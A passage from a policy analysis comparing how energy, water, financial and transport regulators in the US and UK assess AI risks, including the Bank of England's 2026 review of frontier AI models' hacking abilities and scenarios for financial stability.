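Before their workshop at Georgetown University, Crichton and colleagues read the energy summary to find out how utilities use AI. The department discussed AI that could help control energy infrastructure but did not specify whether it meant generative AI or older kinds of model. They had the same trouble with many other sources, and often could not tell whether a company was already using a system, considering it, or had only read about a laboratory experiment. Two of their co-authors worked at another of the department's laboratories, so the criticism probably did not come from hostility to the department.

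The missing detail matters because different kinds of model fail differently in the same conditions. Suppose demand on a grid reached 10,000 megawatts on the hottest day in the training data, at 36°C, and a heatwave now brings 42°C. A simple formula that adds 200 megawatts per degree will forecast 11,200. A model built from decision trees, a common forecasting method, groups each new day with the most similar past ones, so it will forecast roughly 10,000 again. If the true figure is 10,800, the formula leaves 400 megawatts of generation idle, while the tree model leaves the grid 800 megawatts short. A language model might give a control room operator a different number each time they consult it.

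Researchers at Livermore would know all this, so a lack of expertise can't explain the omission. A lack of information is more likely. Crichton and colleagues had trouble finding out how many organizations in energy, water and finance use AI, or for what. They want future sector assessments to report what type of model each company uses and whether it is in production. An agency that only coordinates would have to rely on companies to volunteer that information.

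### From a survey to tests

The Department of Energy has since moved closer to testing. Its *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* describes a three-part program: defending energy infrastructure against attackers who use AI, using AI to improve security, and protecting the AI that utilities rely on. The first part includes methods for evaluation and stress-testing. National laboratories develop the tools, utilities try them out, and universities contribute research.

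A laboratory that can stress-test a model could find out whether a supplier's claimed 5% error rate is really 50%, which no written survey can do. But the program comes from the department's cybersecurity office, and all three parts concern security. Its general aims include trustworthy and resilient AI, but none of the parts is devoted to accidental failures, such as a demand model that fails in a heatwave. The specialists had contributed most on accidental failures in 2024.

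The bodies that oversee grid reliability have mostly been explaining AI to their industry. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a private organization, writes mandatory standards for the interconnected grid under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. It has published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations, which the American Public Power Association summarized for its members. The paper is not binding, but NERC, unlike the Department of Energy, can turn what it learns into a standard.

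In March, Texas RE (2026), the regional body that monitors the Texas grid's compliance with such standards, gave a talk on the basics that described AI as "applied statistics and computing at scale that supports human decisions". That describes a demand forecast well and should help a power engineer ask sensible questions about one. It fits AI agents less well, because an agent may act before any person has made a decision.

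State regulators can go further because they have direct authority over utilities. According to Utility Dive, New York's regulators reported in September 2026 on an audit of how utilities there use AI and warned of a "growing dependency" on it. Such an audit can address the gap that Crichton and colleagues complained about. It requires legal authority and persistence more than machine learning skill, at least until the regulator has to judge whether the utilities' models work.

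In September 2024 the nuclear regulators of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada published joint advice, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They built on established safety engineering, asking how much autonomy an AI system has and what would happen if it failed. This resembles the OCC's approach to banks and suits an industry that already has independent shutdown systems.

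Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, has examined one proposed system in detail. Its *AI Reg Lab* (2026) describes a February session where an energy company and its technology partner discussed a pilot with the regulator's Emerging Technologies team and independent experts. The company wanted to use generative AI to organize old records of its equipment and fill in the gaps, partly with synthetic data (computer-generated substitutes for missing records).

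Suppose a network company has lost the installation dates of 3,000 of its 10,000 cables and uses a model to estimate them from similar cables nearby. To test the model, the company hides 1,000 known dates, and the model gets 95% of them right. But records from the 1950s are more likely to have gone missing than records from the 1990s, so the 3,000 cables are probably older than those in the test, and the model may do much worse on them. The company might then inspect its oldest cables too rarely. A session has a reasonable chance of finding the problem if it brings together a cable engineer, who would know which records tend to be missing, and a statistician, who would know why that makes the test misleading.

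Ofgem's format combines in-house staff with outside experts, and Ofgem promises to publish findings from every session so that other companies can learn from them. But one session on one pilot is a small sample, and a company that volunteers its system for scrutiny is probably more careful than most. Pressure to use AI more widely is also growing. *AI deployment in electricity networks* (Yu, 2025), an independent review whose final report the British government released in September 2026, recommends moving the electricity system to "AI-enabled, risk-based operation and planning" and speeding up the use of proven AI, with clear governance as systems become more autonomous. If network companies follow this advice, Ofgem will have many more systems to examine than it can bring into a lab one at a time.

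### What the EPA has published on AI

The EPA's main public guidance on AI risk in water takes up about two pages of its cybersecurity guide for utilities (EPA, 2023), which it revised in August 2024. The agency thought utilities made little use of AI at the time but might adopt it widely for controlling pumps, monitoring water quality and planning growth. It warned that a malfunctioning system could disrupt service and damage equipment. The causes it listed were incorrect installation or training, unexpected inputs, poorly trained staff or vendors, and an adversary who takes control of the AI or feeds it corrupt data.

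This list is better than the agency's modest resources might suggest. It includes unexpected inputs, which are close to what the energy department calls extrapolation, and corrupt data, which is close to what the department calls poisoning. The main omission is misalignment. An agency can evidently name most of the important failures by reading what other agencies have written.

The guide is much weaker on what a utility should do about them. Suppose a waterworks uses a model to decide how much of a chemical to add to muddy river water. A manager who reads about "unexpected data inputs" may check whether a sensor is broken. The energy department's explanation of extrapolation points to a less obvious danger, that the sensor is right and the river is muddier than on any day in the training data. A water engineer who understands this can easily guard against it by testing the dose on a sample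 of the water before relying on the model.

For remedies, the EPA mostly refers utilities to general frameworks from CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes voluntary technical standards. The EPA's own checklist, which utilities can use to assess themselves, has no question about AI. The closest questions are whether the utility keeps an inventory of its equipment and whether vendors must report security incidents and vulnerabilities. The inventory would list a computer but could miss a model inside a product the utility bought. The reporting requirement would not cover a vendor that retrained its model and made it less accurate in droughts.

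Crichton and colleagues judged the EPA's sources on AI to be dated and short of detail. The sources they list include a 2023 paper on AI in the agency's homeland security work and an inventory of AI that the EPA itself uses, neither of which is mainly about utilities. They relied on academic reviews to learn how water companies might use AI. This criticism has limits, because they did the research for a June 2024 workshop, two months before the EPA revised its guide, and were looking for uses of AI rather than risks. They found no current examples of AI in water companies' computer networks or control systems. This probably reflects gaps in the sources more than an absence of AI, since commercial security software has used AI for years.

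The EPA must have submitted an assessment under the 2023 executive order, because GAO counted one for every sector. Crichton and colleagues worked from published reports by the energy and treasury departments but had nothing comparable from the EPA. The public documents available for comparison are therefore an energy summary devoted to AI and a short section of a water cybersecurity guide. The EPA's unpublished work may be better than that section.

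### Borrowed speakers and a specific warning

Since 2024 the EPA has continued to rely on others for AI expertise. In February 2026 it held a two-hour briefing on threats to utilities. The speaker on AI came from NIST, warned about manipulated inputs and poor operational decisions, and directed the audience to NIST's frameworks, according to Water Online's *EPA Threat Briefing Highlights Expanding Cyber, Physical, And AI Risks*. Sharing expertise this way is cheap and sensible, but a general framework leaves a utility with 12 employees to do most of the work of deciding whether to trust its new pump software. Crichton and colleagues heard the same complaint from several sectors, where smaller companies struggle to apply overlapping frameworks without advice on which steps matter most.

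In September 2026 the EPA and WaterISAC, the water industry's threat-information center, devoted most of a quarterly bulletin to AI. WaterISAC's *National Security Information Sharing Bulletin* (2026) covers how AI is changing cyberattacks and how utilities can use it to detect threats, analyze sensor data and respond to incidents faster. This helps interest utilities in AI, so the lack of detailed public advice on how AI tools fail is a bigger problem than it was in 2024.

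The EPA's most specific work on AI concerns a danger it could recognize without knowing much about models. Companies selling AI services had been using public records laws to ask utilities for operating data. One requested all of a utility's 2026 logs from the system that monitors and controls its equipment. In June, the State of Tennessee's *EPA Advisory* (2026) passed on a warning from EPA officials that data combined from many utilities could reveal patterns and weaknesses that no single utility's data would show. The officials advised utilities to consider how sensitive each request was and to decide accordingly, within state law.

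The advisory describes a real practice, explains the harm and identifies the decision a utility has to make. Recognizing the danger required knowing what the logs contain and how an attacker might use them, and water and security specialists have that knowledge.

### The EPA's wider work on cyber risk

GAO had criticized the EPA's assessment of ordinary cyber risk before AI became a large part of the problem. In an August 2024 audit whose findings Hinchman later presented to Congress, GAO found that the agency had looked at threats, vulnerabilities and consequences separately but had never combined them into a sector-wide assessment. Without one, the EPA could not be confident that its programs dealt with the greatest risks. GAO also found that the agency had not made sure that one of its main tools, which utilities use to assess their own vulnerability, gives credible results.

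The EPA responded fairly quickly, publishing a risk assessment and management plan for the sector in January 2025, and GAO closed two of its four recommendations. The assessment followed six categories of threat that the agency had developed with the industry in 2024: supply chains, extreme weather and natural disasters, physical and workforce security, contamination, decaying infrastructure, and cybersecurity. AI is not a category of its own, though an attack on an AI system could come under cybersecurity. A model that fails by accident has no obvious place in the list. The plan's measures of success were broad and qualitative, and the EPA said it would look for quantitative ones.

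The self-assessment tool has taken longer. In February 2026 the EPA told GAO that independent experts would finish reviewing it late that year, more than two years after GAO had asked for the review. The delay is relevant to AI because checking whether the tool gives utilities good estimates of risk is similar to checking an AI model. If the EPA needs over two years to check a tool it controls, checking models that belong to hundreds of vendors will be harder.

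The EPA's *Securing the Future of Water* (2025) followed in July, with ten recommendations from a task force that the agency had set up with the industry. They include teaching utility executives about cybersecurity, promoting a few basic practices, and giving small utilities more direct technical help. None mentions AI, but some would be useful for it. The task force wants template contracts and a list of key questions for vendors, and the EPA could add a question about what data a model was trained on and how the vendor tested the model on unusual days.

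### What the EPA can make utilities do

Drinking-water systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess their vulnerabilities, including those in their "electronic, computer, or other automated systems", a phrase broad enough to include AI. But the utilities themselves certify to the EPA that they have done the assessment, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the law sets no specific standard for it. The agency has warned of more inspections and of criminal penalties for false certification, according to Business Law Today's *EPA Warns Water Utilities Against Cyberattacks*. The EPA can use these powers to catch a utility that never did its assessment, but they are much less useful against one that accepted a vendor's accuracy figure in good faith.

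Some policymakers want an independent organization to write cybersecurity standards for water under the EPA's oversight, as NERC does for electricity, and several water associations support the idea. The Congressional Research Service notes doubts about whether the water expertise of the EPA or the states extends to cybersecurity, so such an organization could also bring in specialists. It also points out that an attack on the transmission grid could affect several states, while most water systems stand alone and a failure usually stays within one community. The organization would therefore have to write rules for many separate local failures.

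Cybersecurity is a pressing problem for water utilities. Attackers reportedly struck water systems in at least seven states in July 2026. In 2024 the EPA's inspector general assessed 1,062 water systems serving at least 50,000 people each and found critical or high-risk weaknesses in 97 of them, which served about 26.6 million users in total. CISA can automatically scan utilities' external networks and warn them about exposed equipment. A scan may show that an intruder could reach a pump's controls, but it can't detect a bad AI model, such as one that schedules the pump poorly during a drought.

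### Energy and water against the four-part test

The table applies the working definition of a meaningful assessment to what the two agencies have published on AI.

| Part of the test | Department of Energy | EPA |
|---|---|---|
| Names specific systems and failures | Specific about failures, vague about systems | Vague about both, except in its advisory on records requests |
| Ranks failures by likelihood and impact | No | No |
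| Could expose a company's false claim | Not through the summary; later laboratory tests might | No |
| Could change a decision | Mostly through bodies such as NERC and state commissions | Mostly if utilities choose to follow the advice |

The energy department does better on the first part and has a more promising way to meet the third. Its specialists made no visible difference to the ranking. Ofgem's session comes closer to passing than either agency's documents, because it dealt with one system that a company proposed to use, and Ofgem has power over the companies it licenses. Whether the session could have exposed a false claim depends on how much of the data the experts saw.

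### How much of the difference comes from expertise?

Legal power doesn't explain why the energy summary gives a better account of how AI fails than the EPA's. The Department of Energy mainly coordinates, and it has less power over its sector than the EPA has over its own.

The number of operators doesn't explain the difference between the two texts either, because one clear paragraph on extrapolation would serve 50,000 utilities as well as 50. The EPA could have borrowed that paragraph with almost no effort, since the energy department published its summary four months before the EPA revised its guide. The guide refers readers to NIST, CISA and a joint fact sheet from several countries' security agencies, but not to the energy summary. Expertise is therefore a plausible explanation for the difference.

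Beyond the texts, money and numbers matter much more. The United States has nearly 49,500 community water systems, and 81% of them serve 3,300 people or fewer. Virginia Wright, of Idaho National Laboratory, told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that smaller systems often have no dedicated cybersecurity staff. If the EPA hired the three specialists from the earlier example, together they could review 60 AI systems a year. Fewer than 10% of community water systems serve more than 10,000 people, but reviewing just one AI system at each of these could still take about 80 years. If the utilities all bought their models from 30 vendors, reviewing each product once would take six months.

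Not all electric utilities have much expertise of their own. Crichton and colleagues group them with water companies as organizations that, unlike banks, typically have small technical staffs. But the energy sector has a program through which utilities lend one another cybersecurity staff in an emergency, and a federal department with laboratories. Its advantage therefore comes largely from shared institutions, which gives some support to the view that a sector can pool its experts instead of hiring them company by company.

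The shared support for water has been shrinking. Hinchman told the same subcommittee that the Department of Homeland Security's 2027 budget request would cut its spending on infrastructure assessments by about 42% from the 2026 level, and on CISA's work with companies and sector agencies by about 65%. The subcommittee's senior Democrat, Gabe Amo, called the EPA understaffed for its cybersecurity role, according to Water Online (2026). Congress has authorized technical help with cybersecurity for water systems of every size but has not specified any funding for it.

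With so few people, the EPA may have been right to put AI second. CISA's regional staff told GAO that many water systems lacked basic protections such as changing default passwords. Experts at the May hearing warned that AI is making water systems easier to attack (Society of Environmental Journalists, *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Threaten Water Sector, Experts Say*), but a utility's first defenses are mostly the same basic ones. A specialist who spent a year on dosing models that few utilities had yet bought might have prevented less harm than someone who spent it getting pump controllers off the public internet. The case for putting AI second is weaker now than it was in 2024, because the EPA is helping to show utilities what they could do with AI.

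## Finance: can supervisors assess AI through the firms they supervise?

Banks were checking their models long before most utilities had any, and bank supervisors have years of practice judging those checks. If existing methods are enough to oversee AI in any industry, they should be enough in finance. Supervisors read a bank's validation report, question its managers and compare it with its rivals, but they seldom test a model directly.

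Assessing AI through supervised firms works best for models that a bank owns or uses. In 2026 financial supervisors also had to assess a model that most of their firms could not obtain, because criminals might one day use a similar model to attack those firms.

### The Treasury Committee and the Bank of England

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England, the FCA and the UK Treasury of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI that exposed customers and the financial system to serious harm. About three-quarters of UK financial firms were already using AI. The Committee worried about loan and insurance decisions that customers could not understand, bad financial advice from chatbots, dependence on a few American technology companies, and trading systems that might react alike in a crisis.

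The Committee wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what senior managers must answer for. It also wanted the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests. It wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026, and could not see why the Treasury had been "so slow to use the new powers".

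In the Bank's reply of April 1, Breeden defended its technology-neutral rules but was vaguer about the stress tests and the suppliers. She agreed that stress tests were valuable and wrote that the Bank was working AI scenarios into its cyber and operational testing, but gave no date for a test. She also reported that Treasury officials were still gathering evidence on the suppliers.

Breeden also listed how the Bank keeps up with AI. It and the FCA survey firms every two years. In May 2025 it set up a consortium with the industry to study issues such as dependence on outside model providers and how AI could spread panic in markets. It held three roundtables with banks and insurers in late 2025. Almost all of this involves asking firms what they do. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, drew on such evidence when it judged that firms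 had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that endangered the system, but that this could change quickly.

Supervisors can sensibly ask banks what AI they have deployed, because banks usually know. But asking is unlikely to reveal that a model is unsafe if the bank has not noticed the problem itself.

The Committee's criticism was therefore about half right. The Bank had been studying AI for years, and a taskforce of firms and authorities had already written two scenarios for firms to rehearse in which attackers use new AI technology. But the Treasury had not designated any suppliers, and the Bank had not run an AI-specific stress test.

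### Who knew what about Mythos

Within weeks of Breeden's letter, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave access only to selected organizations. Banks rely on a lot of old, interconnected software, so supervisors wanted to know how dangerous the model was. Their usual method of relying on banks to validate models was little help, because banks without access to this one could not validate it.

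The regulators turned to other parts of government and to industry. In May, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, a forum the Bank chairs with the trade body UK Finance, brought firms and financial authorities together with the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defense agency. The group then ran a webinar for regulated firms and published guidance in June, which the NCSC helped write.

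The Bank, the FCA and the Treasury also issued a joint statement in May, published on the FCA's website. It warns that frontier models already exceed "what a skilled practitioner could achieve" in cyber work, and do it faster, at greater scale and for less money. The Bank made a weaker claim two months later, when it described the test results more carefully.

The Treasury Committee wrote to the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, on June 25 to ask about this. Bailey (2026) replied on July 9 that the Bank's sources were its regulated firms, the AI developers, the AI Security Institute and the NCSC. He described no tests of Mythos by the Bank, but wrote that the Bank was dealing directly with leading developers and learning from the new models how to protect its own systems. He gave only a general picture of firms' defenses because the details about particular firms were confidential, so outsiders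 cannot check how well supervisors had judged any one bank.

When asked who was in charge, Bailey said that regulators, government and the security agencies shared responsibility for cyber resilience, with the Treasury as the lead department for finance. The arrangement gave the Bank access to skills it lacked, but carried the usual risk that each body assumes another has checked.

In July the Bank started a Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum. According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), its members include regulators, the Treasury, the NCSC and financial firms that have access to advanced models. The Bank can therefore learn about these models through firms it supervises. A firm that has run one on its own code can tell the Bank how many flaws the model found and how long they took to fix, which the Bank could not learn from a laboratory test. But firms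 with early access are likely to be large and well defended, and the Bank could learn little from them about a small building society that depends on an outside software company.

### The reasoning about attackers and defenders

The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) includes 16 pages on frontier AI, probably the most thorough public assessment of an AI risk by any sector regulator discussed so far.

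The Bank began with tests by the AI Security Institute, in which the newest models carried out attacks with many steps that would take a skilled professional days. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished one difficult task in under 11 minutes, compared with about 12 hours for a human expert. Recent models also completed both of the institute's simulated attacks on small company networks, which no earlier model had done.

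The Bank included two caveats about these results. Nobody was defending the test networks, so the tests did not show that a model could reliably break into a well-defended bank without being noticed. The institute had also given reasons why its tests might understate what the models could do. Both caveats came from specialists, but the Bank understood why they mattered.

Better AI helps defenders too, because they can find their own flaws first. In the Bank's view, three things will decide which side gains more:

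- **Further progress.** Models may improve more at attacking than at the slower work of checking, ranking, fixing and testing.
- **Access.** Developers restrict their best models, but attackers may steal them, bypass the safeguards or wait for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The Bank cited evidence that these trail the best closed models by only four to eight months.
- **Adaptation.** A bank has to confirm that a flaw is real, find which of its services are exposed, write or obtain a fix, test it and install it. Old systems and complicated approval procedures slow every step.

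If the estimate of four to eight months is right and applies to hacking, open-weight models would match Mythos between August and December 2026. Restricted access gave banks only a little time.

Attackers have another advantage, which the Bank mentioned and simple arithmetic makes clearer. Consider a bank with 100 unfixed flaws, each with a 1% chance that an attacker exploits it before the bank fixes it. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one attack succeeds is

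1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Fixing flaws twice as fast might cut each chance to 0.5%, but the total would still be about 39%. Because the attacker needs only one flaw, defenders have to do well on nearly all of them.

### Three scenarios

Since none of the three factors is predictable, the Financial Policy Committee described three ways in which events could go.

| | What happens | Main danger to finance |
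|---|---|---|
| Best case | Capabilities spread slowly, and firms find and fix flaws faster than attackers can use them | Constant patching, which sometimes causes outages, and dependence on a few AI developers |
| Middle case | Models improve but cannot reliably attack strong defenses alone; large firms adapt and smaller suppliers lag | One failure at a shared supplier, or in energy or telecoms, hits many firms at once |
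| Worst case | Attack capabilities improve and spread quickly, and firms adapt too slowly | A growing backlog of known flaws, and attacks on several firms at once that disrupt payments and trading |

Even the best case includes a danger that does not require an attacker, because every change to a bank's software can break something. The Bank cited Mozilla, which fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its usual number. It also cited the security company Palo Alto Networks, which reported 26 vulnerabilities in May instead of its usual handful.

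Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank installs 200 fixes a month and one in 200 causes an outage, so it has one such outage a month. If AI raises the number of fixes it must install to 1,000 a month and the bank keeps up, it has five outages a month. If it also rushes its tests, so that one fix in 100 goes wrong, it has ten. If it instead installs only 800 of the 1,000 fixes, with its usual care, it has four outages a month but ends the year with 2,400 known flaws unrepaired.

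A supervisor with no knowledge of neural networks could collect every number in that example from a bank's change records. The supervisor could then ask whether the bank knows which fixes matter most and can undo a bad one quickly. This is the most convincing case for the view that sector knowledge and existing rules are enough.

The middle case depends on knowing how firms in the industry are connected. If ten banks each have a 5% chance of a serious outage in a given year and the causes are independent, the chance that five or more have one in the same year is about one in 16,000. If all ten use the same supplier and every outage comes from it, the chance is one in 20. Each bank looks equally safe in both situations, so a supervisor who examined them one at a time would miss the difference.

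### What the Bank worked out for itself

The assessment combines borrowed evidence about AI with the Bank's own analysis of finance.

| Part of the assessment | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| What the models can do in an attack | AI Security Institute; METR; figures from Anthropic and other companies |
| How AI is changing real attacks | NCSC |
| How soon attackers will have similar models | AI Security Institute; the research group Epoch AI on falling prices |
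| What faster patching does to financial firms | The Bank |
| How disruption spreads through shared suppliers | The Bank, with similar work by the International Monetary Fund |
| The three scenarios | The Bank |
| What firms should do | The Bank, FCA and Treasury, on the basis of existing rules |

The division of labor was mostly sensible. The AI Security Institute does not know how a failed software update would affect payments between banks, and the Bank would gain little by repeating the institute's tests. The July assessment is good evidence that a regulator can rely on another body's knowledge of AI models, provided the regulator knows its own sector well and the other body is candid about the limits of its results.

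It is weaker evidence that the Bank could have caught a mistake. For example, the Bank reproduced a chart estimating the length of the hacking tasks that each model can complete with 80% reliability. The longest task in the tests takes a human 12 hours, and the institute capped how much text each model could process. A test provides little evidence about abilities beyond its hardest task, and a model allowed to process more text might do better. The Bank included both limits in the small print below the chart, but if the institute had left them out, someone at the Bank would have had to think to ask about them.

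Some of the figures also came from companies with an interest in them. Anthropic reported that Mythos had found 23,019 candidate flaws in open-source software, of which it had disclosed 1,596, or about 7%, to the software's maintainers. The rest may include false alarms as well as real flaws that nobody had yet had time to check. The July assessment states the number of candidates as fact, while Bailey wrote two days after its release that Anthropic "claimed" it. The exact number hardly matters to the Bank's argument, because even 1,596 new flaws mean a lot of patching.

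On the four-part test of a meaningful assessment, the Bank did well at identifying specific failures, such as botched patches and the collapse of a shared supplier. But it didn't give even a rough probability for any of the three scenarios. That is understandable, since nobody had a record of such attacks to count, but it leaves a bank's board unsure how much to spend on preparing for the worst case rather than the middle one. The US sector agencies also gave no probabilities in 2024, when they had less time and a worse template.

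The assessment did not test any firm's claims, but the Bank has other ways to test them. Under its CBEST program, testers imitate real attackers and try to break into a firm's systems, so a bank that exaggerates its defenses runs some risk of being found out. Business Quarter reports that the Bank is now updating CBEST to reflect what attackers can do with AI. Supervisors have much less need to understand the attacker's model when they can test the defenses.

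### What it asked firms to do

The July assessment mostly repeated the recommendations in the May joint statement. Firms' boards should understand the risk and fund the response, including replacing systems that their makers no longer support. Firms should be able to find, rank and repair flaws faster and in larger numbers, using automation where it helps. They should know which outside software they depend on, restrict access to their networks, consider AI-based defenses, and practice recovering from an attack.

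The Bank imposed no new duty, but it asked whether the current standard of recovery was high enough. It gave two examples of what it might expect for the most important services: the ability to rebuild a system from nothing in an isolated environment, and a stand-in facility that keeps a minimum service going. A firm needs these whether the attacker was a person or a model, so the Bank's existing staff can set such standards and inspect firms against them.

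Smaller firms often run simpler systems, but they are harder to help because they have fewer specialists and can less easily afford constant updates. The Bank thought this might justify shared defenses, and welcomed a plan by GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, for a national cyber defense system that uses advanced AI. In effect, it was recommending that firms pool their experts, as others recommend for regulators.

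### AI inside the financial system

Existing methods carry over most easily to cyber defense. The Bank was less confident about agents that make payments or trade. Payment systems have to produce the same definite result every time, and models do not always do that. If an agent pays the wrong person, it is not obvious who authorized the payment or who bears the loss.

Trading firms told the authorities that they were using more autonomous AI mainly for research, coding and surveillance, and rarely let it trade on its own. The Bank expected that to change if such systems began to beat older models in tests. It asked whether regulators could see what many agents were doing together and intervene. To find out, it is helping the Bank for International Settlements, an organization owned by central banks, build a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios. This is machine learning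 work, and reading individual firms' reports would not replace it. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank raised the same concern in its November assessment, that agents responding to similar information could make markets more volatile.

Breeden had defended the existing framework in April. At the end of June, however, she signaled for the first time that agents might need their own rules, according to teiss' *Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI*. "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents," she said, and she thought it unrealistic for a person to approve everything an agent does. She was not talking about credit models and fraud detectors, so her remarks don't show that the framework is failing for them.

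### From July to December

The Treasury's first designations took effect on July 13 and covered four cloud providers: the relevant arms of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. On November 17 it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The Bank, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA jointly oversee all nine, but only for particular services whose failure could hit many firms at once.

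The Committee had asked for the major AI and cloud providers to be designated by the end of the year. The nine designated firms include the major cloud providers but no specialist developer of frontier models, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, although Google and Microsoft sell AI as well as computing. Firms may use other developers' models through a designated cloud service. Regulators can then ask whether the service will stay up, but this does not establish whether the model gives sound answers. International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services* reports that the rules also leave each bank responsible for its own suppliers.

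The gap matters because much of the AI that banks rely on comes from outside suppliers. The 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found third-party AI in 53% of the systems that firms consider most important (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). If a supervisor asks a bank how the model in one of those systems works, the bank may not know.

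The regulators are consulting until January 19, 2027 on how to recover the cost of overseeing suppliers, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). If suppliers pay, the regulators could hire technical staff without charging banks or taxpayers, though they would not be obliged to spend the money on people who understand AI.

Progress on the stress test was slower. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that the Bank was still considering the idea in October. In November the Bank announced that its 2027 test of cyber and operational resilience would include a scenario with frontier AI, and that in December the authorities would rehearse their response to several simultaneous incidents. This only partly meets the Committee's demand, because the Committee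 wanted to prepare firms for market shocks caused by AI, such as a wave of automated selling, whereas the 2027 test is about services that stop working.

The rules have hardly changed. The regulators published non-binding practices on AI and cyber risk in November, because AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack. A separate consultation on cyber risk, open until February 26, 2027, explains how existing requirements apply and adds no new ones. The FCA's October collection of good and poor practice goes some way towards the guidance the Committee wanted. It drew partly on the FCA's AI Live Testing program and Supercharged Sandbox, so some of the FCA's evidence comes from watching firms try out real systems.

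Firms expect the danger to grow. In research by the Bank of England and the FCA, 88% of responding firms thought frontier AI's hacking ability would have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) for November agreed. It also put more emphasis than in July on how hard it is to control AI agents, singly and in groups, as recent incidents had shown.

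Supervisors in other countries face the same models. *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Bailey told the G20 in August that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders". In June, the Financial Stability Board, which he chairs, published twelve draft practices for adopting AI responsibly in finance and opened them for consultation. One deals with cyber risk and includes early lessons from frontier models. The practices could give a supervisor in a small country a list of questions for a bank, though the supervisor would still have to recognize a bad answer.

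### A regulator with fewer tools: US credit unions

The Bank of England is large and expert, and it has close ties to a government institute that tests AI models. The US National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) shows how supervision through firms works without those advantages. Credit unions are cooperatives that take deposits and make loans, and many are small.

GAO's May 2025 audit found that the NCUA lacked two tools that the banking agencies had. Its model risk guidance was too narrow and too short on detail for credit unions or its own examiners to learn from it how to manage AI risks. GAO recommended broader guidance, and the NCUA generally agreed. The NCUA also had no power to examine the technology companies that supply credit unions. In 2015, GAO had asked Congress to consider granting that power, and it repeated the request in the 2025 audit because Congress had not acted.

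The April 2026 guidance on model risk does not solve the first problem, because it is for banks, mainly large ones. Only Congress can act on the second. Neither problem is a shortage of machine learning staff, but the lack of access to suppliers would limit what such staff could do.

Suppose a company sells the same loan-approval model to 100 credit unions, each of which makes 500 loans a year. Normally 2% of borrowers default, which is ten at each credit union. A fault in the model raises this to 3%, or 15. An examiner who visits one credit union and sees 15 defaults can't conclude much, because a sound model would produce that many or more about 8% of the time by chance. Across all 100 credit unions there would be 1,500 defaults instead of 1,000, which is too large a difference to be chance.

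An agency that could examine the supplier might see the pooled figures immediately. The NCUA could also compile them by asking every credit union which model it uses and how its loans have performed. This would take longer and would show that something was wrong but not what. The staff would not need to know how to build a model, but someone would have to think of combining the figures.

The US Treasury has helped mainly by describing the problem. In March 2024 it published a report on AI and cybersecurity in finance, based on 42 interviews. The report found a widening gap between large institutions that can build their own AI and small ones that cannot. A second report, published in December 2024, covered the uses and risks of AI across the industry and drew largely on public comments. Both relied on what companies told the department. The reports are useful for deciding where to look, but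 a credit union's examiner would find little in them to help judge a particular model.

### What supervisors report about their own skills

In the University of Cambridge's 2026 study of 130 authorities, 47% of regulators cited a lack of AI talent. In a December 2025 survey of 148 supervisors about supervisory technology, the software they use in their own work, 54% reported too little capability to assess AI tools.

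These figures suggest that the shortage is common even in finance, where one would expect it to be mildest. They do not measure how well anyone supervises. Some officials may overstate the problem because they want a larger budget. Others may report no problem because they know too little about AI to see what they are missing. The two surveys may also have reached many of the same authorities, in which case they are not fully independent evidence.

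The larger difficulty is that a supervisor can need AI skills either to use AI in its own work or to judge the AI that a bank uses. A survey on supervisory technology probably reveals more about the first, and a "lack of AI talent" could refer to either.

An authority can be good at using AI but poor at assessing the AI used by the firms it supervises, or the reverse. The Bank of England has given its staff off-the-shelf AI assistants for summarizing documents and writing code. Using an assistant well teaches an examiner very little about whether a lender's credit model will stay accurate in a recession. A small authority that uses no AI, but has hired someone who spent ten years validating models at a bank, may be much better placed to judge that.

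Supervisors who build or test their own tools develop some of the skills they need to assess firms' tools. The Bank also uses machine learning to help forecast economic growth and to predict which banks may get into trouble. A tool that monitors 1,000 firms, ten of which will run into trouble, might flag 50, including eight of the ten. It would catch most of the problems, but 42 of its 50 warnings would be false. Staff who have had to decide whether that is good enough, and whether the tool only learned the details of the last crisis, will ask better questions about a bank's fraud detector. They will learn much less if a vendor does the testing for them.

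The Prudential Regulation Authority is exploring language models that would extract data from documents and answer supervisors' questions about them. Such a tool could search every bank's validation reports in an afternoon and list those that omit how many versions of a model the developers tried, but someone at the regulator would first have to know that this number matters.

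## Transport: can a regulator judge a system it cannot test?

While bank supervisors learn about AI mostly from the banks that use it, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) learns about it mostly from what goes wrong on the road. NHTSA writes safety standards, leaves manufacturers to certify that their vehicles meet them, and looks for defects in vehicles already on the road. It does not approve cars before they go on sale. Aviation regulators, by contrast, want proof of safety before an aircraft carries passengers.

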